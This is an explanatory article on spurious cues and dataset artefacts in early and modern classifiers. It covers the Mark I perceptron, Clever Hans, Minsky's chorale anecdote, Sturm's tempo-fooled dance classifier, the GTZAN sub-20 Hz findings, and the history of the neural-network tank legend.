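# Spurious cues and dataset artefacts in early machine learning

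## How early pattern classifiers were trained and tested

A classifier is a program or machine that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. It can give the right answers for the wrong reason when the examples people collected contain a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in those examples but has no dependable link with what the builders wanted it to recognise. Such stories go back to the first trainable classifiers, of the late 1950s and 1960s. In one, a machine sorted photographs by the darkness of the film. In another, a program told pieces of music apart by the notes in one corner of the page. Some of these stories rest on documents and others mainly on repetition, and all are hard to judge without knowing how small the early machines were and how people trained them.

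People train such a classifier on labelled examples. Each example pairs an input with the class that people have recorded as correct for it, such as a slide of a ship with the label "ship". Nobody tells the machine what a ship looks like. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes training as requiring a statistically representative sample of inputs paired with outputs, and a procedure for adjusting the strengths of connections when the output is wrong. It matters a good deal that the sample is representative, because a label records which class is correct but not why.

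### The Mark I perceptron

The best-known classifier of the period was the perceptron, which adds up weighted evidence from an input and compares the sum with a threshold. According to Dobson's *Early Machine Learning and Artificial Animal Intelligences*, in 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, sent the US Office of Naval Research a proposal to build one. The funders had military uses in mind, but Rosenblatt thought of the work as psychology. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he calls a perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and refers readers to Marvin Minsky, already a critic, for the views of "the loyal opposition".

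In the Mark I Perceptron, an image fell on a 20 by 20 grid of 400 photoresistors, placed where a camera would hold its film. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes how the machine turned this image into a decision. Each photoresistor switched a relay on if enough light reached it, so the machine received 400 dots that were either on or off, with no greys. Wires ran from these sensors to 512 association units, which served as fixed feature detectors. Some wires counted towards switching a unit on and others against, and the unit came on when the balance exceeded a threshold. A computer program chose the connections more or less at random, to avoid building in any deliberate bias. Each unit therefore responded to an arbitrary scatter of light and dark points rather than to a recognisable feature such as a wing or a mast.

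Training left this wiring unchanged and adjusted the voltage that each association unit passed on to one of eight response units. A small electric motor could turn a potentiometer (a variable resistor, like a volume knob) to set this voltage anywhere between −11 and +11 volts. The 512 potentiometer settings were the adjustable weights and the machine's whole memory. Each response unit added the voltages from its association units that were on, and output 1 if the sum exceeded a threshold close to zero and 0 if it did not.

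Write aᵢ for the state of the i-th association unit (1 if on, 0 if off), wᵢ for its weight and θ for the threshold of the response unit. The machine assigns the image to the class if

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > θ

and otherwise rejects it.

### Training by correcting errors

The operator of the Mark I began by clearing its memory, which took the motors about twenty minutes. He then showed the machine a slide and let it respond. If the response matched the label, he left the weights alone. If it didn't, he threw a switch that sent a correcting voltage to the motors of the active association units, checked every few seconds whether the response had changed, and stopped when it had. Nagy (2011), a former doctoral student of Rosenblatt's, writes in his slides *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* that the Mark I learned letters "by being zapped when it made a mistake".

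On paper the rule takes one line. Let y be +1 for an image that belongs to the class and −1 for one that does not, and let η be the size of a correction. After a wrong answer,

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η y aᵢ

and after a right answer nothing changes. Since aᵢ is 0 for a unit that is off, only the active units move.

Suppose there are four association units with weights 1, 2, −2 and −1, a threshold of 0 and corrections of size 1. A slide of a ship switches on the first, third and fourth units. The sum is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, which is below the threshold, so the machine outputs "no ship". The label is "ship", so y = +1 and each of the three active weights goes up by 1. The weights are now 2, 2, −1 and 0. When the same slide is shown again, the sum is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the output is "ship".

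As Nagy summarises it, Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights fits all the labels, and every example keeps being presented, error correction will reach such a setting in finite time. The theorem requires only that the weights reproduce the labels, so a setting that does this through some accident of the data also satisfies it. For example, a fifth unit might come on for every ship slide and for no other, because whoever prepared the ship slides left a bright speck near one edge. Each error on a ship would raise the unit's weight, and errors on the other slides would never lower it, because the unit is off for them. Units that respond to parts of the ship's outline would also come on for some of the other shapes, and errors on those shapes would lower their weights again.

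### Small pictures and few examples

The datasets were tiny. For automatic training, a slide projector fed the Mark I from a tray of 40 slides, or 80 in the double version. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reports experiments on the machine, most of which used a handful of training examples and between 6 and 79 test showings of each shape. In the first experiment, the target was the letter X. The machine responded to all ten test showings of X, but also to 53 of the 90 showings of nine other letters, a false-alarm rate of 59%. Simpler shapes gave better results. After training on a cross, the machine detected all 78 crosses, with false alarms on 17% of the other patterns.

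Murray wanted to read aerial photographs, but the Mark I could not use them. Its grid was so coarse that a good photograph, reduced to black and white dots, became, in his words, "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". The laboratory instead traced objects from photographs, filled in the outlines and copied the silhouettes on to slides. One half of the machine, trained on a ship silhouette, detected it in all 12 showings on a plain background and in 20 of 24 against a clutter of lines or dots. The showings all used one silhouette in different positions, so they tested whether the machine could cope with a shift across the field of view, not whether it could recognise another ship.

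A held-out test uses examples from the same collection as the training examples, gathered under the same conditions but set aside during training. An external test uses examples gathered separately, under other conditions. Murray's trials resemble held-out tests, though they are narrow even by that standard. A held-out test can easily miss a spurious cue, because the examples set aside usually contain the cue too.

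### Spurious cues, artefacts and overfitting

The Mark I perceptron was not built to favour shape over other properties of an image. Hay and colleagues list geometric form, position in the field of view, size and frequency of occurrence among the properties it might use. They add that training could "generally" get it to classify on the basis the operator wanted.

The manual by Hay and colleagues also contains a good illustration of a dataset artefact, a regularity introduced by how the data are gathered, prepared or labelled. To save the operator from setting the correct response by hand for every slide, the laboratory drilled a small hole in each one. Light through the hole fell on a sensor in the top row of the grid, and the position of the spot switched the response units to the right answer. The operator had to unplug the top row from the rest of the network, which Hay and colleagues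 present as a wiring instruction, without mentioning any danger. If someone had later used the same slides with the top row reconnected, the spot of light would have given the machine the label of every slide, in testing as well as in training.

A perceptron would have been well suited to picking up a cue such as a spot in a fixed place. Rosenblatt explains that the simple machines carried a response over to a new image only to the extent that it lit the same sensors as earlier images. The spot would light the same sensor every time, whereas a ship could appear anywhere in the frame and light different ones.

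An artefact is a spurious cue only if it helps predict the label, which a scratch across all the slides in a tray does not. Spurious cues can also occur in carefully prepared data. For example, ships under way leave wakes, so a classifier that relies on wakes to detect ships will do well until it is tested on ships at anchor.

Confounding is a design flaw in which some condition of data collection varies with the label, so nobody can tell their effects apart. Suppose one person draws all the circles with a thick pen, and another draws all the squares with a thin one. Even a perfect score on these drawings would not show whether a classifier relied on shape or line thickness.

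Overfitting is a different fault from the one in the famous cases, though many retellings confuse the two. A classifier overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur even in held-out examples from the same collection. Rosenblatt describes what amounts to the extreme case in a proof. His perceptron has one association unit for every possible image, and each unit responds to that image alone. Each unit's weight starts at zero, and training sets it to +1 or −1 to match the image's label. This machine can reproduce any labelling, even one chosen by coin toss, but it cannot classify an image outside its training set because the weight for that image is still zero. Rosenblatt thought the construction uneconomical and of little practical interest.

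A small perceptron can memorise much less. In Rosenblatt (1963), *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*, Carl Kesler and George Nagy describe a simulated unit with five inputs, which they tried to train on every possible division of ten patterns into two classes. Over 64 sets of patterns, the unit learned 3,186 of 65,536 divisions, or about 5%. Some of the rest were impossible for any machine, because a set could contain the same pattern twice under opposite labels. Keeping the machine small gives some protection against overfitting, but it does not protect against spurious cues, because even a unit of this size can use a single input that matches the label.

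The two faults also produce different test results. If every tenth drawing in the circles and squares example is set aside for testing, a classifier that has memorised specks of dust on individual training drawings will do badly on the ones set aside, which will reveal that something is wrong. A classifier that relies on line thickness will do as well on those as on the rest, because the same two people drew them all. Testing it on drawings by a third person would reveal the fault.

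### Clever Hans

The usual precedent for the problem is Clever Hans, an Orlov trotter belonging to Wilhelm von Osten. The horse answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and telling the time by tapping his foot before large crowds in Germany. According to Horse Journals' *Clever Hans*, a popular account, the psychologist Carl Stumpf formed a commission of 13 people to investigate, and it found no tricks. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then asked what else could produce the answers.

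Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. A horse that can calculate should do equally well either way, but Hans did worse when the questioner didn't know it. Pfungst concluded in *Clever Hans* that the horse needed some stimulus from his surroundings.

Pfungst then varied what the horse could see by fitting him with large blinders and having the questioner stand to one side, where Hans could still hear him. Hans struggled to see the questioner, so Pfungst sorted the 102 trials by whether Hans had succeeded. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner, but in only two (6%) of the 35 in which he certainly did not. Pfungst classed the remaining 11 trials as undecided, and 18% of those answers were right. These percentages measure the effect of sight, not of the questioner's knowledge.

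The undecided category mattered more in an earlier series, when the blinders were too small. Hans answered correctly in 24% of the 25 unseen trials, 82% of the 44 seen trials and 72% of the 39 undecided trials. Von Osten counted the undecided trials as unseen. Counted that way, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anybody, which would have suggested that he needed no visual sign.

Von Osten's own experiments had confirmed his false theory that Hans heard the questioner's inner speech. When he blocked the supposed sound, with ear-muffs or by closing his nose and mouth, 19 of 20 answers were wrong; when he left it a path, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers in both conditions, and also when he did not ask the question even in his head. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten expected the horse to fail when the sound was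 blocked, and he was unknowingly giving the signs himself.

The signs were head movements. After asking a question, the questioner bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped and drew back his foot. Pfungst had two observers time the jerk and the horse's reaction with stop-watches to check that the jerk came first. For von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, the early series gave poor results, and in one of them Hans reacted before the jerk every time, but the later series mostly showed the predicted order. Controlling the movements gave better evidence. When the questioner deliberately suppressed them, Hans failed, and people who knew the signs could make him tap any number they chose.

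## Bach chorales told apart by a corner of the page

In *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a short Web of Stories talk recorded in January 2011, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recalls a friend in Italy who had a perceptron that took images as input. The friend had trained it on musical scores of chorales, which are hymn tunes set for several voices, and it had learned to tell Bach's chorales from those by students at the local conservatory.

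The friend showed his data to Minsky, who noticed a difference in the notes in one corner of the pages. The corner held a single whole note in one set but, he thought, usually four quarter notes in the students' set. The machine could have sorted the scores by that corner alone. According to Minsky, the friend then checked the data and told him his guess was right.

Minsky first says the notes were in the lower left corner, then says they were in the lower right. The lower right makes more musical sense, because a piece that finishes at the bottom of a page often ends on a long note, while four quarter notes there would suggest that the music continues on the next page. If that is what happened, the cue came from the page breaks and not from the quality of the composition.

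The account is partly first-hand, since Minsky saw the scores and spotted the difference himself. That makes it stronger evidence than the story about photographs of tanks, which he tells next and does not claim to have witnessed. But he gives no name, date or publication for the Italian work, and does not say how many scores there were. If the machine dates from the early 1960s, he was recalling events from about half a century earlier, and his hesitation over the corner suggests that he no longer remembered the details well.

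The friend's check may also leave open whether the machine used the cue. If he looked at the corner of every page and found the same difference throughout, he confirmed only that the cue was available. To test whether the machine used it, he would have had to cover the corners and see whether the machine did worse, or swap them between the two sets. He may have done so, but Minsky does not mention it.

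### A worked example

A small invented example shows how easily a perceptron could pick up such a cue. A whole note is an open oval with no stem, and a quarter note is a solid oval with a stem, so a bar of four quarter notes has much more ink than a bar with one whole note. In the example, a machine reduces each page to black and white cells, and we look at only five of them. The first four are side by side in the last bar, and the fifth is on the bracket that joins the staves, which is black on every page.

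Each black cell counts as 1 and each white cell as 0. The machine outputs "student" if the weighted sum is above 0 and "Bach" otherwise. All the weights start at 0, and after each error the operator adjusts them in steps of 1, using the Mark I's rule.

| Page | Cells | Sum | Answer | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, first page | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | Bach (wrong) | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Bach, first page | 1 0 0 0 1 | 2 | student (wrong) | 0 1 1 1 0 |
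| Student, second page | 0 1 1 1 1 | 3 | student (right) | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Bach, second page | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 | Bach (right) | 0 1 1 1 0 |

Two corrections are enough. The pages have small flaws, as real ones would. On the first Bach page, the outline of the whole note has blackened a cell, and on the second student page, a quarter note has printed too faintly to register. The final weights amount to a count of the black cells in the rest of the bar, so neither flaw affects the result.

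A real machine would also have cells covering the rest of the page, but the notes there vary from piece to piece within each set, so corrections to those weights would tend to cancel out. Pasting the last bar of a student's page onto a page of Bach would expose the fault. The sum would rise to 3 and the machine would output "student", even though Bach wrote every other note on the page.

### The PAPA machines in Genoa

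The most plausible candidate for the Italian perceptron is one of the PAPA machines, which the physicist Augusto Gamba and his colleagues built in Genoa. The place, the period and the visual input all fit. PAPA stands for "Automatic Probabilistic Programmer-Analizer", as Palmieri and Sanna (1962) spell it in *A new PAPA machine* when they cite their own earlier description.

The link to Genoa is a guess, however, because no known source makes it and no music experiment by the Genoa group is known. The group's 1962 papers include Palmieri's *Electronic circuits and memory of the first PAPA machine*, Bertero's *Errors and self-learning in PAPA*, and *Preliminary experimental results with PAPA no. 2* by Gamba, Palmieri and Sanna. None of the titles mentions music, although the last could cover almost any kind of picture.

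In outline, PAPA viewed each picture through a set of masks with random patterns of clear and opaque spots. Behind each mask, a unit came on if the light passing through exceeded a threshold. During training, PAPA recorded how often each unit came on for each class, whereas the Mark I learned from its errors. PAPA then classified a new picture by comparing the units' responses with these frequencies.

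Suppose unit i comes on for a fraction pᵢ of the Bach pages and a fraction qᵢ of the student pages. If the units are independent of one another, the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. A unit that is on contributes log(pᵢ/qᵢ) to the case for Bach, and a unit that is off contributes log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)). The difference between these two amounts is the unit's weight:

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ))

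This makes the machine an ordinary perceptron, except that its weights come from counting. With natural logarithms, a unit that comes on for 95% of the Bach pages and 5% of the student pages has a weight of about 5.9. A unit that comes on for 55% of the Bach pages and 45% of the student pages has a weight of about 0.4.

A mask with spots all over the picture would not isolate a corner, so extra ink there would probably shift many units slightly and none of them decisively. PAPA could still have relied on the corner, because fifteen units with a weight of 0.4 together count for about as much as one with a weight of 5.9. If the same patch of ink shifts all fifteen, they are not independent, and the sum would count that patch fifteen times.

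Minsky knew of the Genoa design, because he and Seymour Papert described what they called a "Gamba perceptron" in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). It was built from units like PAPA's, which each added up light from across the whole picture and applied a threshold. Many of the book's theorems concern machines whose feature units each depend on only a few points or a small region. In today's terms, a Gamba perceptron is a neural network with one hidden layer. Minsky and Papert's familiarity with the design makes it a little more likely that the friend worked in Genoa, but it is no evidence that anybody there tested the machine on music.

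### Ballroom dances sorted by tempo

Better evidence for this kind of failure in music comes from audio classifiers. Bob Sturm, a music computing researcher, uses the word "horse", after Clever Hans, for a system that appears to solve a problem but does not. In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System Is a "Horse"* (2014), he proposed a way to test whether a system's score comes from characteristics confounded with the labels, and tried it on three leading systems.

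*The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) examined one classifier in more detail, a deep neural network that sorted recordings into seven ballroom dances, such as the tango, the rumba and the waltz. The dataset held 698 half-minute excerpts from a website about ballroom dancing, and its compilers wanted systems to learn the rhythmic pattern of each dance. Sturm trained the network on 492 excerpts and tested it on the other 206. It classified 190 of those correctly, or 92%.

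The excerpts' tempos were also closely related to their labels, because dance competitions prescribe a tempo for each dance, although some of the recordings fell outside the rules. Sturm built a classifier that used only tempo, giving each recording the label of the training excerpt with the nearest tempo. It did far better than chance, and when he first doubled or halved the tempos of certain dances, it did about as well as the network. The second result overstates what tempo alone can do, because choosing whether to double or halve requires already knowing the dance, but it shows what a network could achieve if it used some other hint to choose the right multiple.

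Sturm then altered the test recordings. Shifting their pitch by as much as 16% made little difference. But changing their speed by at most 6% while preserving pitch, with the change chosen separately for each recording, reduced the network's performance to chance. Similar changes to the recordings it had got wrong raised its score to perfect. Because Sturm searched for the smallest change that would flip each answer, the fall to chance is a worst case and does not predict how the network would do on recordings that happened to be slightly fast or slow.

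At about 95 to 96 beats per minute, the network classified every test recording of the cha-cha-cha as a rumba. It classified them all as tangos at 129 to 130, waltzes at 140 to 143, and sambas at 145 to 147. A waltz has three beats to the bar and a cha-cha-cha has four, so a system that had learned the rhythm of a waltz should not have confused the two at any speed. Sturm also played the network regular bursts of noise, stressing every second, third or fourth burst. Stressing every third burst did not make the network favour the waltz.

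Tempo is a more sensible cue than the corner of a page, because it partly determines whether music suits a dance's steps. Queen Mary University of London's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* points out that a "horse" may be adequate for some applications. A program that chose records for a dance class might work well using tempo alone, but it would be no use for finding tango rhythms in music of any speed.

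### Inaudible sound in the GTZAN recordings

The closest audio counterpart to the chorale story involves sound that people cannot hear in GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 half-minute excerpts, 100 for each of ten genres. In *The GTZAN dataset*, Sturm (2013) counted 100 published works that had used the collection to evaluate genre classifiers. Apart from his own work and a paper that cited it, he found only five with any sign that somebody had listened to the recordings.

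When he identified the recordings himself, he found 50 exact repetitions and another 21 pairs of excerpts from the same recording. All 100 blues excerpts came from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae excerpts were by Bob Marley. Splitting such a collection at random will leave many test excerpts sharing an artist or a recording with excerpts in the training set. A classifier can then score well by recognising an artist's sound, or even a particular recording, without learning much about the genre.

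*Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) investigated classifiers that had performed unusually well on GTZAN. *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (Andén and Mallat, 2013) had reported error rates as low as 8.6%. The classifiers' features measure the energy of the sound in a series of frequency bands and, at the second order, how that energy fluctuates over time. Some of the bands lie below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing.

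The researchers first split the collection in two ways. One split was random, as in the original work. For the other, they removed 70 repeated or distorted excerpts and put all of each artist's recordings in either the training set or the test set. They then filtered the test recordings to weaken everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, and checked that they could not hear the difference. The table gives the accuracy of four of the six systems in per cent; guessing would score 10.

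| Features | Andén and Mallat | Random split | No shared artists | Random split, filtered | No shared artists, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional spectrum | 82.0 | 78.0 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 30.1 |
| First-order scattering | 80.9 | 79.2 | 55.0 | 31.6 | 22.4 |
| Second-order scattering | 89.3 | 88.0 | 66.5 | 50.8 | 44.5 |
| Adaptive scattering | 91.4 | 85.6 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 44.5 |

Separating the artists lowered the score of every system in the table by 17 to 25 percentage points. The filter lowered the first-order system's score on the random split by nearly 48 points, although a listener would have judged the music unchanged.

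Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues filtered only the test recordings, which could exaggerate how much the systems gained from the inaudible band. The filter produced very low values in that band that were absent from the training data. These values might have caused errors even if the band had contributed little to the systems' original success. Performance might have dropped much less if the systems had been trained on filtered recordings.

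In a separate experiment, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues trained a simple decision tree on only the 12 first-order features that came from below 20 Hz. With the random split, it assigned 60.4% of the recordings to the right genre, close to the result Tzanetakis and Cook published when they introduced the collection in 2002. When the training and test sets shared no artists, accuracy fell to 22.5%.

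So the inaudible band contained enough information to predict most of the labels. The drop to 22.5% suggests that much of this information identified particular artists or recordings, perhaps through the equipment or the mastering, rather than the genres themselves. The researchers did not trace the low-frequency sound to its source, but they recommended removing it before training when it is irrelevant to the task.

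Genre classifiers may depend on another irrelevant property, the frequency to which the musicians tuned. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) shifted the pitch of recordings and found signs of this dependence in a genre classifier.

### Identifying composers from scores

Researchers still train classifiers to recognise composers, but usually from symbolic scores, which encode the notes as data, so a classifier cannot rely on ink in the corner of a page. Other spurious cues remain. Simonetta, in *Style-based Composer Identification and Attribution of Symbolic Music Scores* (2025), reviewed 58 studies and warns that a system may reach a high score by separating historical periods, genres or national traditions. Many of the studies use Bach, Mozart, Haydn and Beethoven. A program can often tell Bach from Beethoven by distinguishing baroque from later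 music, but that will not help a scholar decide which of two contemporaries wrote a disputed piece.

The question behind the Italian experiment was sensible by that standard, but there was a problem with the pages used to test it. If the students were imitating Bach, as students of harmony often do, the broad differences in style would have been small, and a machine relying on the music itself would have needed to find finer ones.

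Simonetta also criticises the many studies that report plain accuracy on collections in which some composers have far more pieces than others. If 90 of 100 pieces are by Bach, a program that always answers "Bach" is 90% accurate. He recommends balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each composer and would give the same program 50% in a two-composer test. This measure would not have revealed that a machine was using the corner of the page, because the machine could have done equally well on both sets. His recommendations for cleaner collections and stricter separation of training and test pieces therefore matter more here. But even strict separation would leave the cue in place if every Bach score came from one edition and every other score from another.

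## The tank photographs and the story told about them

After the chorales, Minsky told a second story, about photographs of tanks. It is much better known, though people usually tell it differently than he did. In the standard version, the US Army wants a neural network that can detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on half of each set. It classifies the other 100 photographs correctly, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

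In the story, the network passes a held-out test but fails an external one because the weather in the photographs was confounded with the label. The example is so neat that people have questioned for more than thirty years whether someone invented it.

### How the story changed

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, has collected about two dozen versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. None traces back to a report by anyone who took part. The earliest printed version he found is by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart.

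In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) call the tank story "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", referring to the attempt to model the mind with neural networks. They set it in the early days of the perceptron and give no source. In their version, the Army photographs a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks clearly sticking out from behind the trees. The trained network also works on pictures held back from training. To make sure, the researchers take more pictures in the same wood, and the network fails completely. Someone finally notices that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

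Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story almost word for word in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, which came out the same year. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman points out that the book omits the words "the legend of", so it presents the story as fact. Television probably helped to spread it. Branwen found a similar story in an episode of the documentary series *The Machine That Changed the World*, which the BBC broadcast in November 1991, and a 1994 tutorial for chemists by Goodacre, Neal and Kell attributes the story to the BBC programme *Horizon*.

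Fernando Pereira, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had heard a version that didn't mention the weather. In a message to RISKS Digest (1994), an online forum about the dangers of computers, he described a US defence contractor whose network found even well-hidden tanks but did no better than chance on new images from the client. The images with tanks in the original training and test sets had a different average brightness from those without. Pereira called the story "possibly apocryphal" and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened.

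Neil Fraser's web page *Neural Network Follies* (1998) is the earliest version in Branwen's collection to give the now familiar figure of 200 photographs, half of which the researchers lock in a vault for testing. Fraser moved the story to the 1980s and reversed the weather, so that the tanks were under cloud and the network was detecting the colour of the sky. He added that the story might be apocryphal, "but it doesn't really matter". *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, has the same numbers and weather. Yudkowsky had seen several versions but had never found an original source, and he warned that the story "might or might not be fact".

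In his 2011 talk for Web of Stories, Minsky said that a perceptron at an American research institution had learned to separate forest scenes with and without camouflaged tanks, and got every one right. According to Minsky, the researchers discovered a few hours later that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, which left one set of pictures slightly darker. The perceptron was measuring the total light in the scene. His version does not include the Pentagon or a failed test on new photographs.

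Two further versions differ in how the fault is discovered. In the USS Clueless blog post *Stardate 20011113.1448* (2001), the network has to tell Warsaw Pact tanks from NATO tanks, and somebody finds the cue by analysing the network. In Blay Whitby's 2012 introduction to artificial intelligence, which Branwen quotes, the Army drives tanks around a range in the morning, and a photographer returns to the empty range after lunch. The fault shows when the network labels a picture "tank" even though a sand dune completely hides the tank.

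| Version | Supposed cue | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Shadows; tanks on a sunny day | "Someone" | After failure on new pictures of the same wood |
| Pereira in RISKS Digest, 1994 | Average brightness | Unnamed investigators | After failure on the client's new images |
| Fraser, 1998 | Colour of the sky; tanks on a cloudy day | "Someone" | After failure on the Pentagon's new photographs |
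| USS Clueless, 2001 | Weather; Warsaw Pact tanks on an overcast day | "Someone" | By analysing the network after too many wrong answers |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Weather; tanks on cloudy days | Not stated | After failure in the Pentagon's own tests |
| Minsky in Web of Stories, 2011 | Film development | The researchers | Within hours, by a method he does not describe |
| Whitby, 2012 | Angle of the shadows; tanks in the morning | Older members of the laboratory | After a correct answer that should have been impossible |

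The cues in the table differ in what a network would need to detect them. A perceptron could detect a difference in film development from the total amount of light, whatever the weather. Telling morning from afternoon by the shadows requires some sensitivity to their direction. A network that relied on the colour of the sky would have needed colour photographs with some sky in them, but the Mark I perceptron received only black and white dots.

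Some versions of the story also change the kind of mistake the network makes. In a 2001 book by Andrew Ilachinski, which Branwen quotes, the network learns every image in its database and then fails on images outside the training set. This failure could be ordinary overfitting, but Ilachinski attributes it to the clouds and the time of day.

The many versions add little evidence, because many tellers were repeating one another. *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) shares a sentence with Fraser's page, about a computer that watches for an enemy tank "hiding behind a tree". Yet it changes the weather in the tank photographs back to sunny and tells the story as fact. If the weather can change between a text and its near copy, it is not surprising that it also changed between lectures.

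The story may also be older than the printed versions. Chris Brew told Branwen's readers in 2017 that he had heard a version in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network, and another reader remembered the story from a master's course in 1990. Both were recalling it decades later, but their accounts fit the Dreyfus brothers' description of the story as already a legend.

### Fredkin's question from the audience

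Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who worked on machine vision in the early 1960s, said the story came from him. In an email that Branwen reproduces, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles "about half a century ago" where somebody gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks was taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

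Fredkin almost certainly sent this email to Yudkowsky, who quoted it in a reply to somebody else's post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. Branwen names Yudkowsky as the recipient, gives the date as 26 February 2013, and says he is copying the text from Yudkowsky's own quotation. The post refers to Yudkowsky in the third person, so a reader who takes the line "Ed Fredkin has since sent me a personal email" as part of the post will conclude that Fredkin wrote to somebody else. But the line appears among the replies, below the question to readers that ends the post.

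Fredkin had noticed that a cue was available, as Minsky did with the corners of the music pages, but he does not say how the speaker replied or whether anybody tested his suggestion. Minsky's friend at least went back to his data.

It is also unclear how much data the speaker had. Fredkin mentions only two pictures. If they were the whole collection, the net could have separated them by any difference between them, and the experiment could not have shown that it recognised tanks. If they were slides from a larger collection, the difference in weather might not have held for the rest, and Fredkin would have needed to see many more pictures to know whether it could account for the results.

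Fredkin's version, like that of the Dreyfus brothers, puts the tanks in sunshine, which makes it a little more likely that their legend began with his remark. But he was writing more than twenty years after their article and had probably heard others tell the story in the meantime. Minsky's version may not be independent of Fredkin's either, because the two men were colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for years.

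### The case for a legend

Branwen concludes that the events "probably never happened", and that the story is "definitely not real as usually told". He bases this partly on the lack of sources. People who cite anything for the story cite a recent retelling, such as Dreyfus's, and the citations go no further back. If the events were real, he would expect the citations to lead eventually to some obscure report, even if it differed from the popular version. Kaufman adds in *Detecting Tanks* that many people would have worked on such a project, yet nobody has come forward to correct the story.

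The missing records matter more if a real failure was likely to leave a record that people could find today. If a real failure had probability r of leaving such a record, and no record would exist without a failure, then a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the failure happened by 1 − r. The odds fall by 90% if r is 0.9, but by only 30% if r is 0.3.

For military work of the 1960s, r may well have been low. Laveen Kanal, whose group at the electronics firm Philco built a tank detector then, wrote in 1991 that the Army classified the project's final reports and that his group could not publish the results. Branwen replies that half a century is long enough for reports to be declassified and for other traces to surface. That is a fair reason to raise r, though nobody knows by how much. Kanal's testimony is better evidence than the missing files. He remembered the method as working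 well, which counts directly against a failure at Philco, but he had no reason to know about anybody else's project.

Branwen also lists contradictions between versions, which differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs, whether the camera was on the ground or in a satellite, and whether the other class was an empty wood, an American tank or a plywood dummy. In a 2007 textbook by Gordon Rugg, the NATO tanks are in sunny Arizona and the Warsaw Pact tanks on the winter steppe, and the network fails in front of a military audience. These details cannot all be true, so people must have invented or altered most of them. But people also embroider real events, so the contradictions are better evidence of how the story spread than of whether it began with a real event.

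The tank story's resemblance to an urban legend does not show that it is false either. It has a moral, a joke at the expense of experts, and a respected institution, and people tend to hear it in a lecture or from a friend of a friend. Urban legends have these features, but so does the story of Clever Hans, for which records of Pfungst's trials survive. The resemblance is a reason to look for documents, but it cannot settle whether the story is true when there are none.

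Branwen suggests that the legend began when Fredkin heard Kanal and his colleague Randall describe the Philco detector and asked whether it was responding to brightness. Nobody in the room could answer. In Branwen's account, the question became a statement as others repeated it. The researchers could not publish a reply because the work was classified, people retelling the story filled in missing details, and Dreyfus eventually published a version.

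This is plausible, but the link to Philco is a guess. Fredkin does not name a speaker, company or year. The "random net" he remembered sounds more like the Mark I, which was wired haphazardly, than Philco's detector. Philco's designers gave the detector's feature units overlapping patches of the image and calculated the weights statistically. If Fredkin heard about a different machine, Branwen's argument from the care Philco took with its photographs does not apply.

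Branwen also argues that nobody confirmed Fredkin's suspicion, because Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would have heard about it and said so. That has some force, but Fredkin's email is a single paragraph about a remark he made fifty years before, so it would be rash to read much into what he left out.

There is therefore no evidence for the standard version, with its 200 photographs and suspicious Pentagon, beyond the retellings. It is still possible that some early perceptron separated a few pictures of tanks by their brightness, and the best evidence for this is Fredkin's memory of having suggested it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, nevertheless lists the tank story as Incident 29, although one of the reports it has on file, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), consists of extracts from Branwen's page.

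### Could brightness have been enough?

The fault itself is possible. A perceptron that gives every point of the picture the same weight measures total brightness, and a suitable threshold separates bright pictures from dim ones. The question is how large the difference in brightness would have to be.

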